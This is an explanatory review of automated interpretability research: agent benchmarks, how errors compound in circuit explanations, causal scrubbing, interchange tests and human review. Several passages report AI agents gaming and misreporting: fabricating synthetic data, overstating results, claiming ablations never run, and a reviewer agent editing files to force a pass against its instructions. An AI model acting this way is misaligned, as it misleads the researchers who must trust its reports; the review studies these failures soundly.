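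The answer key may understate the importance of the two late MLPs. Its figures for them come from removing one at a time, and the remaining one might compensate, as the heads for the third number do for each other.

### Results from newer agents

Newer models have superseded all four that Khan and colleagues tested. In the closest later study, *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), ten agents, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, had to find features instead of explaining circuits. Each agent had to choose the best of 131,072 features in Gemma-2 9B for each of 20 concepts.

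The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for finding features that fire selectively on the concept, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. For features that make the model write about the concept, the best agent score was 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts' choices. The agents also often misread their measurements. But during the search they could only measure activations, not steer features, while some of the experts' features came from public steering demonstrations. So the gap doesn't show how well newer agents would do if they could run causal tests.

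### How far can compiled circuits stand in for natural ones?

Gupta and colleagues argue that their models are a minimum test, because a method that fails on small, clean circuits won't work on large models. The addition results complicate this argument, since Claude and GPT-5.4 both did better on the natural circuit. However, the grading was different and the sample was only ten components. Moving a number from one token to another may also be easier to recognize than some of the operations in the compiled programs.

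Gemini's fall from first place to last is a bigger concern. The training for the compiled circuits makes components outside the circuit irrelevant, and the agents see only components inside it. An agent can therefore assume that every signal it finds is a cause and seldom be marked wrong. Natural circuits also contain backups and signals that nothing uses, so the benchmark may not measure the skill that matters most there, which is telling causal signals from the rest.

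The benchmark's 84 circuits are also less varied than their number suggests. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, checked the 84 models and found that 48 have the same circuit structure as one of eight others, and that one is defective. Models with the same structure can still perform different tasks, so they aren't exact duplicates for an agent that has to describe roles. But an agent that does well on one is likely to do well on others with the same structure. When the same researchers trained models for 30 more programs, 21 failed to reproduce their program's behavior, so each new model needs checking before anyone uses it as an answer key.

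There is some evidence that ordinary training can produce similar algorithms. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers trained normally on algorithmic tasks. They could often extract a simple RASP program from the models that also worked on longer inputs than they had trained on. This supports using compiled circuits as stand-ins for small models of that kind. Unlike a compiled model, which performs only one task, a large language model performs many tasks with the same components.

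## How do errors add up in an explanation of a whole circuit, and how can the whole be scored?

The agents that Khan and colleagues tested often described a circuit's task correctly after misdescribing its parts. Explaining an attribution graph takes more steps than the agents' explanations did, and a mistake at any step can end up in the final explanation. A mistake does more damage when more of the explanation relies on it.

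### Where errors enter

| Stage | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model | The transcoders reach the right answer by a different route | A loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features disappears |
| Pruning | The software removes nodes that matter | Completeness of an acronym graph falls to 0.70 |
| Feature labels | The explainer misreads the examples | "The sum ends in 5", for a feature that needs a 6 and a 9 |
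| Grouping | One group combines separate steps | "Dallas" and "Texas" become one group |
| Naming | The name doesn't fit the group's effect | Removing "Georgia Savannah" makes "Georgia" more likely |
| Narration | The writer adds an unsupported claim | "The model must identify California first" |

A mistake in the replacement model is hard to notice because the graph can still lead to the right answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoders represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, and the usual penalty for using many features can favor this. In the Dallas graph, the same error would replace the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" with a direct edge, and even perfect labels wouldn't restore the missing step.

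Labels that are each accurate can also mislead when read together. In *DECODE* (2026), an expert compared a feature that fires only on "state" with one that fires on "station", "static" and "Stanford". The second feature seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state". A reader who saw a label like "words beginning with sta" would expect that feature to fire on "state" too. Scoring the labels separately would have missed this problem, because each label fit its own feature's examples.

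### Multiplying the errors

If an explanation has n labels, all of them must be right, and each is right with independent probability p, then

P(all right) = pⁿ

An explanation with seven labels is entirely right 48% of the time if each label is right 90% of the time, and 21% of the time if each label is right 80% of the time. For the whole explanation to be right 90% of the time, each label would have to be right about 98.5% of the time.

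These figures can be too pessimistic because features in a group often duplicate one another. Suppose a group has five features, each labeled correctly with probability 0.8, and the group's name is right if at least three of the labels are. The name is then right 94% of the time. Seven such names would all be right 66% of the time, compared with 21% for seven single labels.

That improvement depends on the errors being independent, but one language model usually writes all the labels. If it tends to name the subject of a text instead of what the feature does, it may make that mistake on all five features. In the extreme case, all five labels are right 80% of the time and all five are wrong 20% of the time. The group's name is then right only 80% of the time, no more often than a single label. The wrong labels would also be consistent with one another, which makes them more convincing.

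Shared errors can also make the original figure of 21% too low. If seven single labels were always right or wrong together, the whole explanation would be right 80% of the time.

The calculation also leaves out evidence from outside the labels. In the benchmark of Khan and colleagues, where a typical circuit has two components, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored an average of 0.59 for component roles. Squaring that score would suggest that it understood about 35% of the circuits, but it described 83% of the tasks correctly. It could infer many of the tasks from the example inputs and outputs.

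No published study appears to have measured how errors accumulate from the replacement model to the finished narrative. The closest evidence concerns single features. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines 100 machine-written descriptions that an LLM judge had scored zero. It attributes 43.5% of the failures to poor reference labels, 11% to the judge, 18% to features that fire too rarely to describe easily, and 27% to clear mistakes by the explainer. So more than half of the apparent failures came from the reference labels or the judge. The sample included no descriptions that had passed, so it can't give an overall error rate.

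Compiled circuits would let a researcher give a pipeline the correct labels, then the correct groups, and directly measure how much each correction improves the final explanation.

### A harmless error and a serious one

Multiplying treats all errors alike, but some barely change the story and others reverse it. Consider an invented graph based on the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks which sport the made-up Michael Batkin plays, the model begins its answer with "I", as in "I don't know". The edges are:

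- "Michael" to feature 1: 2
- "Batkin" to feature 2: 4
- Feature 1 to feature 2: 1
- Feature 2 to feature 3: 5
- Feature 3 to the logit for "I": 5

The correct labels are "the name Michael", "unfamiliar names" and "can't answer". If the explainer instead labels feature 1 "men's first names", the narrative hardly changes. The model still detects a name, fails to recognize it and declines to answer.

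Now suppose the explainer labels feature 2 "famous people", an easy mistake if the texts that activate the feature are full of names. The narrative is then that the model recognizes a famous person and declines to discuss him. All the edges still fit this narrative, and the other two labels are correct.

A question about Michael Jordan would expose the error. If feature 2 responds to unfamiliar names, it should be inactive and the model should answer "basketball", but if it responds to famous people, it should be active and the model should decline to answer.

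### Faithful circuits, true labels and correct predictions

A test of an explanation may measure whether the circuit is faithful to the model, whether the labels correctly describe its parts, or whether the explanation predicts new behavior. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

Faithfulness doesn't depend on the labels. Swapping the labels "Texas" and "capital" in the Dallas graph would not change its faithfulness, replacement score or completeness score.

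A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how researchers measure it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a circuit's accuracy could be up to 85 percentage points higher if they kept every outgoing connection from its components rather than only those the search had selected. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) offers stricter tests of whether a circuit preserves the behavior, whether the behavior is confined to it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this paper as part of the evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests.

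Even a well-controlled ablation can support the wrong label. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested a small Qwen model on questions about capitals, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This result fits a label saying that the selected neurons carry information about the right capital, but the answer hardly changed when Yavuz gave them the values they had on other capital questions. They were about equally active on every question, so the model needed them, but there was no sign that they represented any particular capital.

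Predicting the model's behavior is a broader test, and it should include the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports that most of the circuits it tested reproduced the model's correct answers much better than its specific wrong answers. A circuit that answers correctly where the model doesn't is missing something that affects the model's behavior.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a way to test a complete explanation at once, in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the model. Each step must have a value that software can calculate from the input, such as "the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis". The software then makes all the replacements that should be harmless if the explanation is right:

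1. It replaces the activity of each part in the diagram with that part's activity on another input where the step has the same value.
2. It replaces the activity of everything else with activity from a random input.
3. It works back from the output to the input in this way, so that many replacements are in place at the same time.

The test measures how much of the model's performance survives.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. According to the hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones, and head 2.1 checks that every opening parenthesis has a match to its right.

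Suppose the input is "(())()", which is balanced. The software could replace the activity of heads 1.0 and 2.0 with their activity on "())(()", which has three parentheses of each kind and starts with an opening one. It could replace the activity of head 2.1 with its activity on "()))))", where the only opening parenthesis has a partner. Both sequences are unbalanced, but if the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer "balanced".

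The researchers measured performance on a scale where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled. When they added details of how heads 1.0 and 2.0 do their check to the explanation, the model kept 88% of its performance. With details for head 2.1 instead, it kept 84%, and with both it kept 72%. The explanation was therefore roughly right but incomplete, and its errors grew as it became more specific.

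The standard account of induction heads scored lower under this method. In a two-layer model without MLPs, it preserved only 35% of performance on text where induction is often useful. Revising the account to let the head match three tokens in a row and to include other routes for the information raised this to 86%. A clear, widely accepted explanation can therefore leave out most of what produces a behavior.

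Causal scrubbing can also pass a wrong explanation because it can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the test data. If a set of questions about state capitals uses only one city per state, scrubbing can't show whether a group represents the city or the state. It can also overrate an explanation that leaves out parts that work against the behavior, such as the negative name movers in the indirect object circuit.

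Most automatically generated explanations are also too vague to test with causal scrubbing. For example, to test a group called "say a capital", someone would first have to decide what value it should have on every prompt.

Few researchers have adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, later suggested that this is partly because it makes researchers' explanations look bad. Shlegeris also wrote that the work helped convince the team to stop doing interpretability research. The percentages are also hard to interpret. A score of 72% doesn't mean that 72% of the steps are right, and someone from the project admits in a comment on the post to being confused about what the numbers mean.

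### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes changes that should not affect the model's answer, whereas an interchange intervention makes a change that should alter it in a specific way. Gupta and colleagues used interchange interventions in training their models. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind these interventions.

A researcher can test the explanation "find the state, then name its capital" by running it on the Dallas question but replacing the state with the one from the Oakland question. The explanation then predicts "Sacramento". The researcher makes the same replacement in the model by copying the activity of the "state" group from the Oakland run. If the model's answer matches the prediction for 80 of 100 pairs of questions, the interchange accuracy for that step is 0.8. To score the whole explanation, the researcher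 repeats the test for every step.

This test can also catch a label that is too broad. Replacing the group's activity with activity from a question about Georgia should change the answer to "Atlanta" if the group represents the particular state, but should leave the answer unchanged if it represents only "southern states". Because the new activity comes from a real run, the test avoids the extreme values that analysts often use in steering.

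However, Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that a researcher who tests only the wrong hypotheses may miss the actual structure. A good score for one hypothesis also doesn't rule out another that would score just as well.

### Predictions made before the experiment

Most narratives are too imprecise for either method, but a reader can still use a narrative to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. This test covers errors from every stage, because a wrong edge, label or sentence can lead to a wrong prediction. The reader should record the predictions before seeing the results, since it is easy to adjust the narrative afterwards.

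A reader may predict the effects of most interventions correctly without using the narrative. In the Dallas circuit that Arora and colleagues traced, 22 of the 25 groups made little difference to the answer when removed individually, so someone who always predicted "little difference" would be right 88% of the time. A fairer test would include more interventions that change the answer and compare readers of the narrative with readers given only the prompt and the labels.

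Such comparisons are rare. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) considers whether a circuit graph improves predictions over feature descriptions alone. It discusses one example, the test in which Claude Opus 4.7 ranked similar features modestly better when given information about their connections.

The choice of experiments also limits what a score means. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats such scores as averages over a chosen population of interventions. An explanation that accurately predicts the effects of removing single groups may therefore do badly when a researcher removes several together or swaps one for another.

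### Explanations of random networks

A good score is weak evidence if the same method would also find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to social emotions.

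Interpretability methods can make similar mistakes. Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in transformers with random weights. They also cite a proof that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. So even the more demanding causal tests don't prevent these mistakes on their own.

Their remedy is to compare an explanation with explicit alternatives. The researcher applies the same method to B randomized versions of the network and calculates

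p = (1 + number of randomized versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomized versions matches the real network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. A small p means the result would be unlikely if the method were only detecting patterns that randomized networks also produce.

Méloux and colleagues applied this test to probes that predict from BERT's internal activity whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on the later layers came closer to doing so. Random layers can preserve enough information about the words for a probe to use. Probes for parts of speech passed the test in BERT's middle layers, where they did beat the random copies.

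These experiments tested probes, so they don't show how often a pipeline would write a convincing narrative about a random network. Full randomization may also be too easy a comparison for a circuit, because a random network can't name the capital of Texas. Méloux and colleagues suggest several alternatives, including randomizing only part of the network and shuffling the labels. Birardi and Paulo made a similar comparison when they ran swaps with shuffled group names.

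### When several explanations fit

Trained networks pose a problem too, because one network can have several explanations that pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations such as AND and OR.

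They also started from two different algorithms for XOR and looked for each in the network. Both algorithms fit with perfect interchange accuracy, in 159 ways in total. Larger networks generally had more explanations, while networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer. It's unclear how these trends would combine in a language model, which is much larger and trained on far more tasks.

A simpler example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why ablation can't always determine which circuit explains a network's behavior. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher keeps only A or only B, the network still gives the right answer. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, since both are the same size.

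An interchange intervention shows which candidate circuit is correct. The researcher gives the network the input 0 but sets A to 1, and the output is 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0, so it fails. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

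Redundancy of this kind also occurs in language models. Yavuz studied questions that a model answers in two steps. For one about *The Lion King*, the model works out that the main character is Simba and then answers "Scar". In each of three small models, Yavuz chose 12 neurons per question and replaced their activity with their activity on a simpler question whose answer was the middle step. This made the model prefer the middle step, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each set of neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the preference. An explanation that identified only one of these subsets as the neurons for the middle step would be incomplete.

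An explanation of a circuit can depend as much on the analyst's settings as on the model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) extracted circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published methods. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Fixed rules turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most and how many components are involved. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Early layers contributed most according to the most common statement, and late layers according to the next most common.

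Some of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits. The discovered circuits were therefore informative, but two competent analysts could still give contradictory accounts of the same model.

The results of Bayat Makou and colleagues are more reassuring, since their circuits worked interchangeably despite looking different. But the team varied only the input tokens, whereas Mahale varied the method and found almost no agreement in how the circuits behaved. About a third of Mahale's circuits also contained only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, which may be too few to perform the task. To find out whether two different circuits describe the same computation, researchers have to test each one under the conditions that produced the other.

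## Which parts of the work still need a human analyst?

Software can now attempt every step of explaining an attribution graph, from choosing the prompt to writing up the result, but people still make most of the decisions that determine whether the explanation should be believed.

| Step | Who does it in present systems | What a person should inspect first |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the behavior and contrast prompts | Mostly people, though some agents now find behaviors and edit prompts | Whether the two prompts differ only in the respect that matters |
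| Building the graph | Software, with thresholds that people set | How much influence comes from error nodes, and whether the answer depends on where heads attend |
| Labeling | Language models | The most influential nodes near the output, and the tokens they promote |
| Grouping | Clustering software, fixed rules or language models | Any important group that might combine two steps |
| Forming a hypothesis | People or agents | Another explanation that fits the same graph |
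| Designing a decisive test | Mostly people; agents try, with mixed results | What the other explanation predicts |
| Running the test | Software and agents | The code and examples behind the main figure |
| Judging whether the result matters | People, sometimes after a language model has screened the graphs | Whether reading the prompt and answer would have led to the same conclusion |

### Choosing prompts and building the graph

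In most studies of automatic pipelines, people chose the behavior to be explained. Patel and colleagues, for example, wrote their 100 questions about capitals around a middle step they already expected to find. Choosing the behavior in advance makes a pipeline easier to check, but it doesn't show whether software can find a behavior worth explaining.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated much of that search with a pipeline called CHIVE. It collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model flags unexpected behavior. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each and measuring how often the behavior still occurs. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. In one case, Google's Gemma made a coding mistake, and the agent proposed that a function's parameter names had misled the model.

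Agents can produce many contrast prompts with measured effects, but people still supply the initial prompts. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the written explanations as ground truth, because many probably omit important details or are partly wrong. An edit can also change more than one thing. Renaming a parameter might remove a misleading cue, or it might just make the task clearer. If a researcher then uses the two prompts for activation patching, the resulting circuit will mix the two effects.

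Building the graph takes almost no human labor, but an analyst still has to decide whether it contains enough to answer the question. In one of the 100 capitals graphs, Patel and colleagues found no features for the middle step. They had pruned each graph to between 40 and 80 nodes, so pruning might have removed the features. An analyst should check a less pruned version before concluding that the model skipped the step.

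### When experts score below the software

Parkhamchuk and Payne's 2026 LessWrong post, *automating interpretability with agents 2*, initially appears to support automating labeling. It compares three sets of labels for 27 sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B. Interpretability researchers wrote one set using Neuronpedia, where they could test prompts and steer the model. An agent with similar tools wrote another. The third came from Delphi, EleutherAI's labeling software, which prompts a language model to describe each feature from a set of texts that activate it.

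The experts did worst, with an average score of 67.6%, compared with 81.6% for the agent and 83.8% for Delphi. The 58% given in the post's summary is the experts' score on detection, one of the three tests that make up the average. In detection, a language model uses the label to predict which sentences activate the feature.

For one feature, a narrow label scored higher on the detection test than a broader one. The expert wrote that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This label scored 59%, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. The expert's label covers more cases, but it also gives the judge more conditions to apply. If nearly all the activating test sentences contain "so far", leaving out the other phrases barely lowers a label's score.

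Detection scores also don't measure how well a label describes a feature's effect on the output. For another feature, the expert wrote that it anticipates a next word related to applications and scored 55%, while Delphi described the input pattern and scored 85.5%. The agent had a steering tool that could have revealed such effects, but it rarely used the tool because the results didn't raise its score. In one run, it rephrased a label 45 times for a 2% improvement without running any more experiments.

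None of this proves that the expert labels were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne prefer them on five criteria, but the experts wrote those labels to meet the same criteria. A label that confuses a language model might also confuse a person. A fairer comparison would have people use both sets of labels to predict activations and steering results.

Automatic labels are still worth checking. In a separate review of 50 Delphi labels, Parkhamchuk and Payne judged that 19 failed at least one criterion. Seven of those described the inputs of features that are better explained by their effect on the model's output. In an attribution graph, such features often come just before the answer, so mislabeling them can hide the last step of the computation.

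Arora and colleagues scored labels for outputs separately from labels for inputs, and their automatic explainer outscored a human expert on outputs. Software can describe a feature's effects if it is given evidence of them and scored on describing them.

### Grouping without losing a step

Grouping also needs little human labor now, but people still decide how it is done. For example, Arora and colleagues chose the number of groups by hand. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which presents a method for locating knowledge in attribution graphs, instead uses Birardi and Paulo's fixed rules. Fixed rules can produce overly narrow names, but the errors are consistent, so a person can find the cause and correct it.

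Patel and colleagues note that human analysts often work backward from the output, which their own pipeline doesn't do. Working backward is also a good way to review a finished graph. The analyst first checks whether each group that feeds the answer could contain two steps, and can leave groups with little influence on the answer for later.

### Agents are better at ideas than at doubt

Agents can already propose plausible hypotheses. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system in which an agent proposes competing explanations of a feature and tests them with targeted prompts. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes Scribe, an agent that was given a genomics model, a sparse autoencoder and the *E. coli* genome, and told to find interesting features. Scribe found one that tracks ribosomal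 RNA, which human researchers had also found and included in their paper on the model.

Goodfire's researchers also found that agents often suggest good follow-up experiments. They recommend giving several agents the same open question, since one may find something the others miss, and they count agreement between agents as a form of replication. Agreement is weaker evidence if the agents use the same language model, because they may all make the same mistake.

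Agents are much less reliable at deciding whether an experiment has worked. Khan and colleagues found that plans and code often failed at the validation stage. Goodfire's experience suggests that even a test that runs can mislead. Its agents were biased towards optimism. Some generated synthetic data when a bug blocked the real experiment. Others described a mediocre result as a "meaningful signal", or emphasized the one input in a hundred that gave the desired result. They also accepted implausibly good results, such as 100% accuracy caused by a coding error.

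According to Goodfire, software developers can run tests to check their code, but research has no equivalent. Its main remedy is a critic, a second agent that reviews the experiment afterwards or interrupts it while it is running. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. These lessons come from older models, and Goodfire expected many of the problems to fade as models improved. It also found that the time people need to check results was becoming the main bottleneck.

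An analyst can save some of that time by writing down what would count as failure before the agent starts. If the agent later presents a weak result as a success, the analyst can check the result against those criteria instead of arguing over the wording.

### Checking research by running it again

Software can also take over some of the checking. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested MechEvalAgent, the reviewing system Tan had described at an earlier stage. It reviews a project's plan, code, data and report for coherence, reproducibility and generalizability. It checks reproducibility by repeating the experiments without access to the original report, and generalizability by trying the findings on another model, new data or a related task.

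Bai and colleagues tried it on 30 mechanistic interpretability projects. Agents produced 20 of them, half by replicating published research and half by investigating open questions, and people wrote the other ten. One human expert reviewed each project using the same checklist.

MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and it also reported 51 that they had missed. It usually took less than half an hour on an agent's project and about an hour on a human's, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours per project.

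Some problems with a research agent's work can be hard to find from its report alone. In a project on acronym completion, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the replication gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. In a project on indirect object identification, the agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, even though the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's. Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *MechEvalAgent*, had already found agents claiming to have run ablations that didn't appear in their code.

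Running the code made a large difference. The full system agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checklist items. Versions that read only the report, or read the code without running it, agreed on about 45% on average, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no items. This was partly because they marked too many items as failed.

The comparison also favored MechEvalAgent because it reviewed each project three times, and an item failed if any of the three runs failed it. If a single run wrongly failed 5% of sound items, three independent runs would together wrongly fail 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The experts rated the quality of its individual reviews highly, which suggests that most of the extra failures were real, but the experts also co-wrote the paper.

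More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but the checklist also counts repeated code as a failure, so most of the projects did not necessarily reach false conclusions. An analyst still has to decide which failures affect a project's conclusions.

The reviewer also needs checking. In early runs, it sometimes changed the project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions prohibited this. Stricter instructions and file restrictions mostly solved the problem. The reviewer also missed 20 failures that the experts found. In one, an agent reported a neuron's effect as the average for a whole multilingual task, but the figure came only from translation.

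Bai and colleagues propose that software rerun experiments and compare the results with the claims, while people judge novelty, contribution and framing. Their evidence supports using software for reruns, which human reviewers often skip, but gives less support for leaving generalizability to software. MechEvalAgent sometimes checked only whether early layers played a broadly similar role in another model, and the experts considered that insufficient.

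### Does looking inside the model add anything?

An explanation can be reproducible and still add nothing to what an analyst could learn from the prompt and answer. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to test for this. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript of a model's behavior and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated how likely the change was to alter the behavior. In some runs, it could also make five calls to a tool that reads the model's internal activity.

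Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds of tool: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder, which translates internal activity into text. None of them improved the predictions for either of the two target models or with any of the three families of predictor. Their outputs usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The predictor had to guess the connection, and both the part of the prompt and the behavior were usually already visible in the transcript.

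CHIVE's test did not include circuit tools or attribution graphs. A graph might do better than the tools tested because its edges estimate causal effects, which those tools didn't provide. But a graph covers only one prediction, and many of CHIVE's behaviors develop over a whole response. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, circuit-tracer's output also failed to help GPT-5.1 work out a model's hidden rule. Running CHIVE's test with an agent that can explore graphs would show whether they do better.

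Activation-reading tools have done better on other tasks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with natural-language autoencoders outperformed the baselines, and some succeeded without access to the model's training data. A tool may therefore help an agent notice a suspicious concept without helping it predict how a change to the prompt will affect the model. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from such tools as only suggestive, and separating what a tool reveals from what a reader could have learned from the transcript. That separation would be equally useful for narratives about graphs.

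### How much should people hand over?

One view is that the work can't reach a useful scale if people have to be involved in every explanation. Arora and colleagues say practical use requires scaling to more examples and larger models. Tan argues that automating the research won't advance the field unless its evaluation is also partly automated, but adds that nobody yet has the tools to evaluate the automatic evaluators. Cammarata is more optimistic about the models and wants researchers to test explanations of neurons and circuits with experiments "at agentic scale".

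People can't review thousands of graphs by hand, which is a strong reason to automate the work but a weaker reason to trust the results without review. Patel and colleagues' pipeline could annotate a graph for cents and still miss how a model adds numbers.

Another view is that software should propose explanations and people should verify them. Patel and colleagues describe circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses, so an imperfect annotation can still be useful. This division of labor fits the current evidence best, but it becomes less practical as the number of proposals grows. Filtering the proposals with software would help, but people may then never see the ones it wrongly rejects.

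A third view is that complete mechanistic accounts should no longer be researchers' main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on AI safety. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* argues for working on objective tasks because researchers easily fool themselves without them and because even a true insight may be useless.

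Anthropic's team, which developed the attribution graphs for Claude, has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms inside neural networks, but now leans towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch fewer problems. Another is that Claude and other systems have behaved badly in real incidents, and investigators need to find out why.

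This judgment about priorities doesn't show that complete accounts are impossible. Lindsey's team still does basic science and looks for the root causes of unwanted behavior, which requires causal explanations. An explanation of one head or one path could be enough for that. But the change weakens the case for using scarce expert time to label every node in a graph.

### Reviewing the Dallas graph

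Arora and colleagues' graph for the Dallas question shows how an analyst might spend that time. Reading the names of all 64 groups would be slow and mostly wasted effort.

Software can run the removal experiments in advance, and the analyst should start with the results. Removing "Dallas Texas" or "capital city first token" had by far the largest effects, so the analyst can leave the other names until later.

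Next, the analyst should look at the neurons in the "Dallas Texas" group, which merges a city with its state. Removing the whole group can't show whether the model identifies Texas first or connects Dallas directly with Austin, because "Austin" would become less likely in either case.

A more informative test would split the group, as Arora and colleagues did with their earlier, hand-sorted circuit. The analyst would switch off the "Dallas" neurons and check that "Austin" becomes less likely, then repeat the experiment while holding the "Texas" neurons at their normal activity. Much of the lost probability should return if the information passes through the "Texas" neurons, but little if the connection is direct.

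The value of a test depends on how differently the two explanations predict its result:

new odds = old odds × P(result if two steps) / P(result if direct)

Suppose the analyst starts with even odds between the two-step and direct explanations. If removing the whole group has a 90% chance of making "Austin" less likely under both, seeing that happen leaves the odds unchanged, however large the drop. If a strong recovery in the split test has a probability of 80% under the two-step explanation and 10% under the direct one, seeing it would raise the odds to 8 to 1 in favor of the two-step explanation. A partial recovery would suggest that the model uses both routes, as Lindsey and colleagues concluded for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

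The last check is to try the explanation on another question. If the model generally needs the group of neurons for a city and its state, removing the "Los Angeles California" group should stop it from answering "Sacramento", but Arora and colleagues found that it didn't. So until someone runs the split test, the analyst can say that the "Dallas Texas" neurons help the model choose "Austin" on this prompt, but not that the model identifies the state first or answers other capital questions the same way.
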